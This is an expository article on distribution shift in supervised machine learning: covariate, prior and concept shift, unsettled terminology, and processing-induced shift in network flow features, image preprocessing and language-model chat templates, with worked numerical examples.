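# Sources of distribution shift: why the data a learned system meets in use differ from its training data

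## What it means for deployment data to differ from training data

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data it meets in use. The term belongs to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. An engineer building an email filter, for instance, collects old messages, has people mark each one as spam or legitimate, and fits a model that reproduces those marks. Once the model is deployed, or put into use, it sorts new messages that nobody has marked. The filter works about as well as it did in testing if the new messages resemble the old ones, but its accuracy can fall if they don't, and the original test results won't show the drop.

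*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gave the subject its name. Amos Storkey begins the opening chapter with some ordinary cases. A camera company wants to sell its pattern recognition software for other cameras. A government wants to copy a measure against underage drinking that worked in another country. A consultancy offers a network intrusion detector trained on four-year-old data. In each case, someone has to decide whether the old results still apply.

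### The assumption behind a test score

A model receives an input x and should answer with the label y. The joint distribution p(x,y) describes how probable each combination of input and label is. Textbook machine learning assumes that every case, in training and in deployment, is drawn independently from the same p(x,y). Developers rely on this assumption when they hold back part of their labelled data, test the finished model on it, and report the result as the accuracy to expect. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data this way as the simple trick on which machine learning depends.

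If the assumption holds, the practice has a firm mathematical basis. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the standard bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a result about how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. With m test cases, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.014. So, with 95% confidence, a model that errs on 5% of its test cases errs on at most 6.4% of all cases from the same distribution. With 1,000 test cases, the added term is 0.043. The formula does not depend on the model's size or design.

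The bound requires developers to settle on the model before they look at the test cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that otherwise a majority vote over random predictors, chosen because they happened to do well on the test set, can score well there even though its true error is no better than a coin toss. The bound also requires the test cases to come from the distribution in which the model will be used, and distribution shift violates this condition.

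A random split of one dataset cannot check that condition. Such a split often ensures that the parts have identical distributions, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. Deployment data, however, may come from a different source, and their labels are typically missing when the model makes a prediction. If the distribution has changed, the formula still holds for the old distribution but implies nothing about the new one. A larger test set does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the old distribution. The model may do worse in deployment or, occasionally, better, depending on which part of p(x,y) has changed.

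### Two factorisations and the direction of causation

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into parts:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

In the product p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the product p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the frequency of each class and p(x|y), the class-conditional distribution, describes how inputs are distributed within one class. The two products are equal, so the choice between them doesn't matter if nothing changes. It matters when something does, because an event in the world often changes one factor of one product and leaves the other factor alone. Which product that is depends on the causal relationship between inputs and labels.

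Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort classification problems by causal direction, following an earlier proposal by Fawcett and Flach. In X→Y problems the inputs causally determine the label, and in Y→X problems the label determines the inputs.

Storkey illustrates the X→Y case with the task of estimating a person's risk of lung cancer in five years (y) from recent smoking habits (x). The direction is X→Y because a cancer that has yet to develop cannot have caused present habits. Suppose a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke. This alters p(x) but not the risk for a given habit, since other people's quitting doesn't change the risk for someone who keeps smoking (passive smoking aside). As an invented example, let the risk be 10% for smokers and 1% for everyone else, and let the ban cut the share of smokers from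 30% to 15%. A model that has learned the two risks still gives the right answer for each person. However, the change in p(x) alone alters both p(y) and p(x|y), as the overall cancer rate falls from 3.7% to 2.35% and the share of smokers among cancer cases falls from 81% to 64%.

When a model diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, the label y causes the input x. If an epidemic makes influenza ten times as common, patients who have it still show the same symptoms, so p(x|y) is unchanged. But a fever is now stronger evidence of influenza, so p(y|x) has changed. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The probability of the cause given the effect depends on both, so it can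 change when either does. In their example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7, so a program that recognises handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect.

Many classifiers estimate p(y|x) directly, whether x causes y or y causes x. Storkey warns that when y causes x, this can work well while conditions stay the same, but that good past performance is not evidence that the model will still work if p(y) changes.

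### An alarm that becomes less reliable

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a detector raises an alarm on 90% of malicious items and on 5% of benign ones, and that 10% of all items are malicious. The items may be emails, files or network connections. Out of 10,000 items, 1,000 are malicious and set off 900 alarms, while 9,000 are benign and set off 450. By Bayes' rule an alarm is right with probability

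p(malicious | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.667.

Now suppose that only 1% of items are malicious. Of 10,000 items, 100 are malicious and set off 90 alarms, and 9,900 are benign and set off 495. An alarm is correct with probability 90/585, or 0.154. About five alarms in six are now false, up from one in three, even though the detector is the same and the malicious and benign items each look the same as before.

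Other measures of performance barely change. Recall, the share of malicious items that the detector finds, is 90% in both cases. Overall accuracy rises from 94.5% to just under 95%, because the detector is right slightly more often about benign items than malicious ones, and benign items now make up a larger share of the total. An operator who watched only accuracy would see a small improvement, while the analysts who answer the alarms would spend most of their day on false ones.

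### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues turn these distinctions into numbered definitions. Definition 1, the broadest, defines dataset shift as any case in which the joint distributions of training and test data differ, where "test" means the environment in which the classifier will work.

- Covariate shift (Definition 2) occurs in X→Y problems when p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The smoking ban is an instance.
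- Prior shift (Definition 3), in full prior probability shift and elsewhere label shift, occurs in Y→X problems when p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The alarm is an instance.
- Concept shift (Definition 4) is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In X→Y problems p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same; in Y→X problems p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays the same.

For Y→X problems, then, concept shift amounts to class-conditional drift: members of a class no longer look as they did in training.

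The types of shift differ in how much of the old model remains usable. After covariate shift, p(y|x) is still correct, but Schölkopf and colleagues caution that the fitted rule may still need adjustment. A model learned from finite data fits best where training inputs were plentiful, and deployment inputs may lie elsewhere. Storkey gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, where the best line for one stretch of the curve fits the next stretch poorly. Shimodaira, and later Sugiyama and others, therefore proposed giving more weight to training cases that resemble the deployment inputs. Storkey replies that the benefit is computational, because weighting helps a simple model fit the relevant region, while a model flexible enough to fit the whole curve doesn't need it. That is right in principle, but it requires a sufficiently flexible model and enough training data in every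 region, and a developer facing unfamiliar inputs can seldom be sure of either.

Prior shift calls for a different correction. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the inputs of two classes form bell curves with variance 0.5 centred on −1.5 and 1.5. When the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. When the class on the right makes up 80% of cases, the best line moves to about −0.23, although neither curve has moved. Storkey notes that the correction is easy if the new p(y) is known, because it simply replaces the old one in Bayes' rule. If it is unknown, the deployment inputs help to estimate it, even without labels. The detector above fires on 13.5% of items at first and on 5.85% later. If it still flags 90% of malicious items and 5% of the others, the lower figure means that 1% of items are now malicious. Concept shift has no comparably simple correction,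 and Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider it the hardest of the types that researchers had tackled.

Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, say they are more common than not in medicine. The second view seems more realistic for deployed systems, since a move to another hospital can change the patients, the equipment and the way data are recorded at the same time.

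### An unsettled vocabulary

These terms have never had one agreed meaning, and "concept drift" has been used the least consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) found that some authors used it for a change in the definitions of the classes, in a user's behaviour and tasks, or in p(y|x), while others used it for the whole subject. "Covariate shift" was used almost as inconsistently. Cieslak and Chawla had applied it to cases in which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended "dataset shift" for the general phenomenon and "concept shift" for the narrow type.

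The recommendation did not become standard. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint distribution itself, so any change in it over time is concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, knew of the narrower definition but chose the broad one because more and more publications had adopted it. Both definitions are still in use. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in p(x,y) as concept drift, whereas *Drift Happens* (2026) reserves the term for a change in p(y|x). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" mainly for the appearance of classes absent from training, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

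Researchers who work on data streams also distinguish "real drift", a change in p(y|x), from "virtual drift", a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining after real drift, and reweighting or collecting more data after virtual drift. The alarm example counts as real drift because p(malicious | alarm) has changed, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists a change in p(y) among the origins of real drift. But the detector has nothing to relearn about either class. Its operators need to know the new share of malicious items, and the two-category scheme gives them no reason to estimate it.

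Definitions of prior shift also need checking. The closing summary of the 2012 paper contradicts its own Definition 3 by keeping p(y|x) fixed instead of p(x|y), and *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) contains the same formula. The alarm example shows that this formula cannot be right. In the original setting, 66.7% of the items that set off an alarm are malicious, as are 1.2% of the items that do not. If both figures stayed fixed, the overall share of malicious items would have to lie between them and could not fall to 1%. The formula describes covariate shift, as when the cancer rate fell because fewer people smoked. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) keeps p(x) fixed instead, which also excludes the alarm example, since the proportion of items that set off an alarm drops by more than half.

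Webb and colleagues raise a more substantial objection, to the causal conditions themselves. In many real tasks, they argue, some inputs influence the class, some result from it, and others only share a cause with it. Many learning algorithms use only the correlations in any case. Moreno-Torres and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the difficulty when they classify credit card fraud as an X→Y problem because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally say that a thief's purpose determines the purchases. The objection counts against sorting whole tasks into two categories. It has less force against causal reasoning as such, because a person who wants to know what a smoking ban or an epidemic will do to a model must consider the direction of causation, even if the algorithm can ignore it.

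### Types of shift and sources of shift

Covariate, prior and concept shift are types of shift, defined by which factor changes. A source is the event or decision in the world that makes it change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues explicitly separate the two, treating biased selection and changing environments as possible causes of shift, not types of it. Others mix types and sources. Storkey lists covariate and prior shift alongside selection bias and changes of measurement, and Lu and colleagues use the word "source" for the changing factor itself.

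Butler and colleagues show why the separation is useful with a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is accurate at the hospital that developed it but inaccurate at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and apply importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift, but it hardly helps. They then discover that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The right correction was to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues add that a change in p(y|x) may come from an altered causal mechanism, a hidden factor that influences both input and label, or selective recording of cases, and that all three produce the same statistical signature.

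Four sources are worth keeping apart.

| Source | Example | Types it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Data processed or represented differently | Two cameras apply different brightness corrections to the same scene | Concept shift, usually along with a change in the distribution of inputs |
| Biased collection and labelling | A lender learns who repays only from the applicants it approved | Covariate, prior or concept shift, depending on what decided which cases entered the data |
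| Use in a new setting | A model developed on hospital patients serves a general practice, where disease is at an earlier stage | Any of the types, often several together |
| Change over time in what members of a class look like | Spammers adopt a new form of message | Class-conditional drift, which is concept shift in a Y→X problem |

Knowing the type of shift does not reveal its source. Suppose a company's detector scored 0.667 in testing but scores 0.154 in service, and its engineers have traced the drop to prior shift. The company may have sold the detector to a customer who attracts fewer attacks. Or whoever assembled the training and test data may have gathered extra malicious items because a realistic sample would have contained too few to learn from. In that case, the share of malicious items outside the laboratory was 1% all along, and the 0.667 never applied there.

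## The same raw data processed differently

Software usually converts raw data into the numbers that a model takes as input. It may decode and shrink a photograph, cut a text into tokens, or condense thousands of network packets into one row of a table. If developers prepare the training data with one version of this software and the deployed system runs another, the model's inputs differ even when the raw data are the same.

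Storkey calls this case domain shift in his chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. He supposes that the label y depends on an underlying quantity x0 that nobody observes. The model receives x = f(x0), where f is the procedure that measures and describes x0. The relation between x0 and y stays the same, but f differs between training and deployment. A given x then stands for a different x0, so p(y|x) changes.

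Suppose a model has learned from temperatures in Celsius that a reading above 38 means fever, and the hospital then buys thermometers that report Fahrenheit. A healthy patient's temperature of 37 °C now enters the model as 98.6, and the model classifies every patient as having a fever. Neither the patients nor the proportion with a fever has changed. Converting each reading back to Celsius fixes the problem completely, because every Fahrenheit value corresponds to exactly one Celsius value. But if the new thermometers showed only a green light below 37.5 °C and a red light above it, no conversion could determine whether a patient with a red light was above 38. The inputs can be repaired only if the new processing preserves the information that the old processing supplied.

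Sometimes engineers know the form of f but not its parameters. Storkey's example is gamma correction, which adjusts a camera's pixel brightness along a curve with one parameter. Given photographs of similar scenes from two cameras, an engineer can choose the parameter value that brings the two distributions of pixel values closest together. This method needs no labels, but the scenes must be similar. If the second camera photographed a darker place, the correction would also remove that real difference in brightness.

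### How packets become flows

Network intrusion detection is a useful field for studying this source of shift, because its inputs depend on many settings that researchers often don't report. Computers exchange data in packets, and a busy link carries too many for a detector to examine in detail. So most learned detectors work on network flows, which are records that summarise the packets exchanged between two endpoints.

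*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how a flow meter builds flow records. The meter captures and timestamps each packet, then reads five fields (source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol). If an open record in its memory has the same five values, the meter updates that record's packet count, byte count and time of last packet. Otherwise, it opens a new record. When a record closes, the meter exports it, and the model receives features such as duration, average packet size and average gap between packets.

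Much depends on when a record closes. Some connections end with an explicit signal, a packet flagged FIN or RST, but others simply fall silent or go on for hours. Meters therefore apply further rules:

- An idle timeout, also called an inactive timeout, closes a record when no matching packet has arrived for a set time. Pekár and colleagues give typical values of 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks and 60 to 120 seconds on quieter ones.
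- An active timeout closes a record after a set total time even if packets keep arriving. Typical values run from 5 to 30 minutes.
- A packet-count cut-off exports a record after the first N packets, so that a detector can decide early.

A meter that runs short of memory also closes some records early. On very fast links, a meter may examine only one packet in N, which lengthens the measured gaps between packets and misses some short flows.

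Suppose a connection sends a packet every 45 seconds for 15 minutes, 21 packets in all, and a detector has learned to raise an alarm for any flow longer than 600 seconds.

| Setting of the flow meter | Records | Packets per record | Duration of each | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout 60 s, no active limit | 1 | 21 | 900 s | Yes |
| Idle timeout 30 s | 21 | 1 | 0 s | No |
| Idle timeout 60 s, active timeout 300 s | 3 | 7 | 270 s | No |
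| Export after 5 packets | 1 | 5 | 180 s | No |

With the 30-second idle timeout, every pause is longer than the limit, so each packet becomes a separate flow with zero duration. With the 300-second active timeout, the first record covers the packets from 0 to 270 seconds, and the packet at 315 seconds starts the next. The three records' durations add up to only 810 seconds because the pauses between records aren't counted. The alarm goes off only in the first row, although the connection is identical in all four.

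The number of records also changes. Storkey's formula does not cover this because it maps each x0 to a single x. If a shorter timeout splits attacks into many records but leaves ordinary traffic whole, attacks become a larger share of the data. A software change can therefore alter p(y) as well as the inputs.

### Timeouts and a slow attack

In *On the Impact of Flow Monitoring Configuration*, Velan and Jirsik (2020) took an hour of packets from a high-speed backbone link, containing about 14 million TCP connections, and computed the flow records that would result from different timeouts. The same packets produced between roughly 16 million and 24 million records across idle timeouts of 16 to 120 seconds and active timeouts of 30 to 300 seconds.

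The number of records fell unevenly as the idle timeout rose. Many connections in this traffic paused for about 45 seconds, so raising the timeout from 45 to 46 seconds removed a large number of records, exactly as many as there were pauses of that length. A one-second difference between two configurations can therefore change the number of records more than a ten-second difference elsewhere in the range.

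Velan and Jirsik then considered Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and never finishing its requests. In the capture they studied, the attacker sent a fragment of a request every 100 seconds and could hold a connection open for more than 2,470 seconds. Earlier researchers had used machine learning to derive detection models from flow records, and one model required a connection to last longer than 907 seconds. According to Velan and Jirsik, the meter's idle timeout is usually set to 30 seconds. With any timeout below 100 seconds, the meter closes the record during each pause, so no record reaches 907 seconds and the model misses the attack.

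They inferred this failure from the rule, without training or running a detector. The rule came from work on a related attack called Slow Read. It suits this capture poorly under any setting, since at least three-quarters of the connections lasted less than 108 seconds, many because the overloaded server had stopped answering. Still, the reasoning holds for the connections the attacker kept open, and it applies to any model that uses duration or other time-based features.

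Matching the written settings may not prevent the problem. Velan and Jirsik cite Hofstede and colleagues' test of six flow exporters, the devices or programs that build and send the records. Most did not split flows as their configured timeouts implied.

### Complete and partial flows

Researchers usually train intrusion detectors on complete flows, but a detector that must stop an attack in progress receives only the beginning of each flow. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, tested how much this difference reduces detection performance.

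Pekar and Jozsa used CICIDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks and benign traffic from five days in July 2017. They focused on the Wednesday, when most of the attacks were attempts to overwhelm a server. Because other researchers had found labelling errors in the published flow records, they rebuilt the flows from the original packets. They removed duplicate packets, restored the correct order, and set an idle timeout of 60 seconds and an active timeout of 18,000 seconds (five hours) to keep long connections whole. They also closed each flow at its first FIN or RST flag and discarded flows that carried no data. This left 502,350 complete flows, of which 175,987 belonged to four kinds of attack. They excluded a fifth attack, Heartbleed, because it had too few examples. A trial run with a 120-second active timeout had split what appeared to be one long Heartbleed attack into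 11 records.

Next, they cut the complete flows short. One series of partial flows contained only the first two packets, the next only the first three, and so on up to 20. Another series stopped at durations between 5 milliseconds and 20 seconds. Each partial flow kept the label of the complete flow it came from. Pekar and Jozsa then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, in three pairings:

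- training and testing on complete flows;
- training and testing on partial flows with the same cut-off;
- training on complete flows and testing on partial ones.

When the task was to separate attacks from benign traffic, the two matched pairings performed well on records of two or more packets. The mismatched pairing did badly on short records, with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall both falling by up to 30%. The forest became usable at about seven packets according to the paper's summary, and at eight according to its detailed results.

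Identifying the specific attack was harder. Forests trained and tested on partial flows needed at least six packets. Forests trained on complete flows never became stable on partial ones, even at 17 packets, the longest cut-off with enough data. Cutting flows by duration instead of packet count also hurt the forests trained on complete flows, and their scores were more erratic.

A forest trained and tested on two-packet records could tell attacks from benign traffic, so these records contain enough information for that task, even though they contain less than complete ones. The forest trained on complete flows probably failed on them because it had learned durations, packet counts and totals that a flow does not reach until later. When the task was to name the attack, both this mismatch and a lack of information in the two-packet records contributed to the errors.

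The threshold of seven packets is less certain. Flows that end before the cut-off drop out of the test, so each cut-off is tested on a different set of flows. Attacks make up 35% of the complete flows, 62% of the flows that reach four packets and 4% of those that reach 17. About 90% of the attack flows came from one attack, DoS Hulk, whose complete flows averaged nine packets. A typical Hulk record is therefore nearly complete by the seventh or eighth packet, which may largely explain the threshold. Pekar and Jozsa caution that the number comes from a single dataset and algorithm.

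Giryes, Shafir and Wool had reported a more favourable result on the same dataset. Their model learned from complete flows and often needed only the first two or four packets. Pekar and Jozsa suspect that errors in the dataset had made the attacks too easy to recognise. The representation may also explain the result. The earlier model processed a flow as a stream of packet headers, and the first header is the same whether or not the flow has ended, whereas a duration or a byte total keeps changing until the last packet.

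### Features with the same name

Two exporters, the programs that build flow records from packets, can also produce different records from the same packets. CICFlowMeter and Argus, two common exporters, follow different logic. *ConCap* (2025), which describes a system for generating attack traffic, compared that system's traffic with a real network's and found different packet counts but identical numbers of flows, provided that the same exporter built the flows.

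In *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), Vitorino, Pinto and colleagues reprocessed the original packets from three public datasets of attacks on internet-connected devices. They used HERA, a tool built on Argus, and matched the new features to the published ones as closely as they could. They then trained separate models on the published flows and the new ones. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

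| Dataset | Published flows | HERA flows | Random forest, published flows | Random forest, HERA flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | 12.4 million | 14.2 million | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| IoT-23 | 31.4 million | 6.3 million | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| CICIoT23 | 12.1 million | 72.8 million | 59.5% | 64.6% |

Both versions of Bot-IoT come from Argus and contain features with the same names, such as Dur for duration and SrcBytes for the bytes sent by the source. But the published version uses a 5-second flow interval, while the HERA version uses 60 seconds. A Dur of five seconds is therefore near the maximum in the published version but ordinary in the HERA version.

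In IoT-23, the number of records for the Mirai malware fell from 20.3 million to 3.4 million, while the number for Hide&Seek rose slightly, so the counts did not all change by the same factor. In CICIoT23, processing caused a prior shift. Its creators had grouped packets into fixed-size windows, usually of 10 or 100 packets. When HERA grouped the same packets into flows, the benign share of the records fell from 9.1% to 0.8%.

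The scores are weaker evidence. The HERA versions of IoT-23 and CICIoT23 included features that the published versions lacked, such as packet timing for IoT-23 and port numbers for CICIoT23, and some of the improvement may come from this extra information. Vitorino and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single version, so their scores indicate how easily a model can learn from a representation, but not how well it performs when the representation changes.

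Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, had used the same design on two older datasets, one of them CICIDS-2017. Some of the published flows there last over 100 seconds, while HERA's stop at 60. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, ran the same captures through Zeek, Argus and CICFlowMeter and obtained three feature sets that differ in structure, type and number. They too trained and tested each detector on data from a single tool. None of the three studies measured the effect of changing exporters directly, by training a detector on one exporter's records and testing it on another's, though Pekar and Jozsa's mismatched pairing comes closest.

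Guerra-Manzanares and Huang were still right to use one tool, because they wanted to compare networks. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) explains that without shared feature definitions, nobody can tell whether a detector failed on a second network because the traffic was different or because the features were.

Fixing a bug in the software that processes the data can cause a shift. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, call CICFlowMeter's 80 features the de facto standard in flow-based detection research. Pinto and colleagues note that a timing flaw made the program end TCP connections incorrectly. A detector trained on the faulty records has learned patterns produced by the flaw, so upgrading to a corrected version may make the detector perform worse until someone retrains it.

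### Decoding, resizing and colour

Image classifiers trained on servers and installed on phones have the same problem. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues point out in *ML-EXRAY* (2021) that a wrongly prepared image causes no error message. The program still receives an array of the right size and returns an answer.

Numerical scaling is a typical case. Some models are trained on pixel values between −1 and 1, others on values between 0 and 1. If an app sends values in the second range to a model trained on the first, white is still 1, but black is 0, which represented medium grey in training. The classifier still works on the resulting washed-out image, but less accurately.

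Qiu and colleagues introduced preprocessing mistakes one at a time into an Android app and measured how much accuracy several classifiers lost. Using a different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3%. Swapping the red and blue channels reduced it by 7 to 19%, wrong scaling by up to 20%, and rotating the image 90 degrees by 21 to 39%.

*SysNoise* (2023) studied differences that arise even when every program works as intended, unlike swapped channels and wrong scaling, which are mistakes. Turning a JPEG file into pixels requires a mathematical transform, which software libraries compute with different shortcuts. Resizing requires an estimate of the colour at positions where the original has no pixel, and programs may copy the nearest pixel or average several neighbours. Some chips decode an image into separate brightness and colour signals and then convert these to red, green and blue,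 which gives slightly different values from direct decoding.

The *SysNoise* experiments changed one of these steps at a time after training. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 76.4% with its training software. Its score fell by 1.0 percentage point with a different decoder, by 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at worst with other resizing methods, and by 0.1 points with a different colour conversion. Larger models usually lost less than smaller ones in the same family. MCUNet, a very small model for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.3 points from resizing alone. With all the changes combined, including some to the model's own arithmetic, ResNet-50 lost about 4 points and fell below the normal score of the smaller ResNet-34.

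These losses are small compared with those from outright mistakes, but they are large enough to cancel the benefit of choosing a better model. They also recur on every device that uses the other software.

### Templates, tokens and precision in language models

Before text reaches a language model, a chat template adds markers that indicate who is speaking, and a tokeniser cuts the result into numbered pieces called tokens. Spaces and line breaks count as input.

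*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the formatting of conversations can differ between training and production. While training the Laguna models by reinforcement learning, their developers passed token numbers directly from turn to turn, so that the model's earlier output kept exactly the same tokens. The production system instead builds conversations from a template. According to the developers, a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade the deployed model. They therefore added a check after every generation step, which requires the template to reproduce the stored training text exactly.

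Experiments with different templates have found effects of very different sizes. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Gemma 3 with two templates, a generic instruction format and Gemma's own chat format. On one set of eight tasks, the average score was 0.31 with the generic format and 0.21 with the chat format. On another set of 19 tasks, the two formats scored nearly the same. In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), eight templates produced accuracies between 76.4% and 77.3%.

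Even a model's official chat template can lower its accuracy, as it did on mathematics questions for all six models tested in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). Language models usually learn from plain text before they learn from conversations, so they have no single training format for deployment to match. Developers therefore have to test the exact template they will apply to users' messages.

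Numerical precision is strictly a separate matter, because it changes the model's computation, not the input x. But an operator sees the same effect: a system that did well in testing does worse in use. Many operators save memory by storing a model's parameters as shorter numbers, which is called quantisation. *SysNoise* found that this changed the accuracy of OPT, an older family of language models, by less than half a percentage point on four tests. The diffusion-model experiments found no difference between two types of graphics processor when both computed with 32-bit numbers.

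Methods that rely on a model's outputs can fail even when the model's accuracy is unchanged. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined a method that gives a set of possible answers, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time when the model ran with the same settings used to choose the threshold. With different settings but the same quantisation, the figure fell to 84.2% on average and 71.9% in the worst case. Changing only the quantisation could also cause failures. The effect depended heavily on the task. On CommonsenseQA, an easier test, only one of eight models fell below the target when results were averaged across mismatched settings.

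### Repairing the pipeline

Developers can test for this source of shift more directly than for most others because they can keep the raw data fixed. They run the same stored batch through both the training software and the deployed software, then compare the results item by item. Any difference must come from the processing, and finding it requires no labels. If the batch is labeled, they can also score the model on both versions to measure how much the change in processing reduces its accuracy.

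Qiu and colleagues automated this kind of replay for phones. Their tool records the output of each step on the device, runs the same data through a reference pipeline and looks for the first step where the outputs differ. If the model's inputs already differ, the fault is in the data preparation. The tool can then test a specific cause, for instance by reversing the order of the colour channels and checking whether the difference disappears. If the inputs match but a later layer's output differs, the fault is in the model's arithmetic. The team used this method to trace the complete failure of a compressed classifier to one faulty operation in the phone's software.

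The surest way to prevent this shift is to use one pipeline for training and deployment. Where that is impractical, developers can record every setting with the model: the exporter and its version, the active and idle timeouts, any packet sampling, the resizing method, the chat template. Velan and Jirsik urge researchers to publish their flow settings for the same reason. *NetTiSA* (2023), for example, reports an active timeout of 300 seconds and an idle timeout of 65 seconds, which another team can copy. If a setting has to change, developers who kept the raw data can rebuild the training set with the new setting and retrain.

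A company whose model will run on many kinds of device cannot match its training data's processing to all of them. *SysNoise* suggests choosing the processing method at random during training. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method but only 72.1% with the least favourable alternative. Trained on a mixture of methods, it scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of the six tested. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for text, where training on more prompt templates generally raised both the average score and the score on the worst template. In the *SysNoise* experiments, adapting ResNet-50 to unlabelled deployment images, a more general remedy, made it more sensitive to a changed decoder, which then lowered its score by 4.8 points instead of 1.0.

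None of this recovers information that nobody kept. In the worked example, an analyst can merge the 21 one-packet records into one flow of 900 seconds, because each record carries its own time. The analyst cannot split a single long record back into the 21, because it does not contain the times of the packets in between. An organisation that cannot afford to store packets can therefore do more later with short records than with long ones. In live use, however, merging delays detection. Velan and Jirsik note that a detector that waits for the merged record of a Slowloris connection detects the attack only after it is over.

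A detector that must decide before a flow ends never receives the complete record, so its developers have to train it on partial flows instead. *FastFlow* (2025) did this to identify applications. Its classifier needed between three and eight packets on average, depending on the service, and was right in 86 to 99% of cases. But flows reach different lengths by the time a decision is due, and Pekar and Jozsa doubt that operators could maintain a separate model for every cut-off. They also point out that attackers can exploit early decisions. A detector that decides after seven packets cannot detect an attacker who behaves normally until then, even if its training data match the data it receives in use.

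## How the choice of features decides what kind of shift appears

A model receives only the features its developers chose to record or compute. If an omitted fact helps determine the label and becomes more or less common, the relation between the remaining features and the label changes, even if training and deployment run the same software. The same event can therefore be covariate shift for a model that receives this fact as a feature and a change in p(y|x) for one that does not.

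### A change in a variable the model cannot see

Let z be a variable that the features leave out. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x).

The probability of a label for a given x is thus an average over the values of z, weighted by how common each value is among cases with that x.

In this invented example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 (y = 1). Let x = 1 mean that the person has a degree, and z = 1 that the person is fluent in English. Among graduates, 80% of fluent speakers and 20% of the others earn more than $50,000. In the region that supplied the training data, half the graduates are fluent, but in the region where the model is used, only 10% are.

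- Training: p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50
- Deployment: p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

A model that receives both features needs no correction. Of 1,000 graduates in the new region, it predicts 80 high earners among the 100 fluent speakers and 180 among the other 900, for a correct total of 260. The mix of inputs has changed but p(y|x,z) has not, so this is covariate shift. A model without z predicts 500 high earners, almost twice the true number. For that model, p(y|x) has changed, even though employers in both regions treat the same person the same way.

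When z has two values, the change in p(y=1|x) equals the difference z makes to that probability, multiplied by the change in z's share among cases with the same x. Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.24. Leaving z out is harmless if z makes no difference once x is known, or if that share stays constant. Developers can check the first condition on any training data that record z, but the second depends on where and when the model will run.

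Unlabelled inputs will not necessarily reveal the shift either. If both regions have the same proportion of graduates, p(x) is the same in both, and weighting the training cases by x changes nothing.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) analyzes the general case of a hidden variable whose distribution changes. If the variable affects only the cause, the result is ordinary covariate shift when the inputs are the cause and prior shift when the label is. If it affects both the inputs and the label, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change together.

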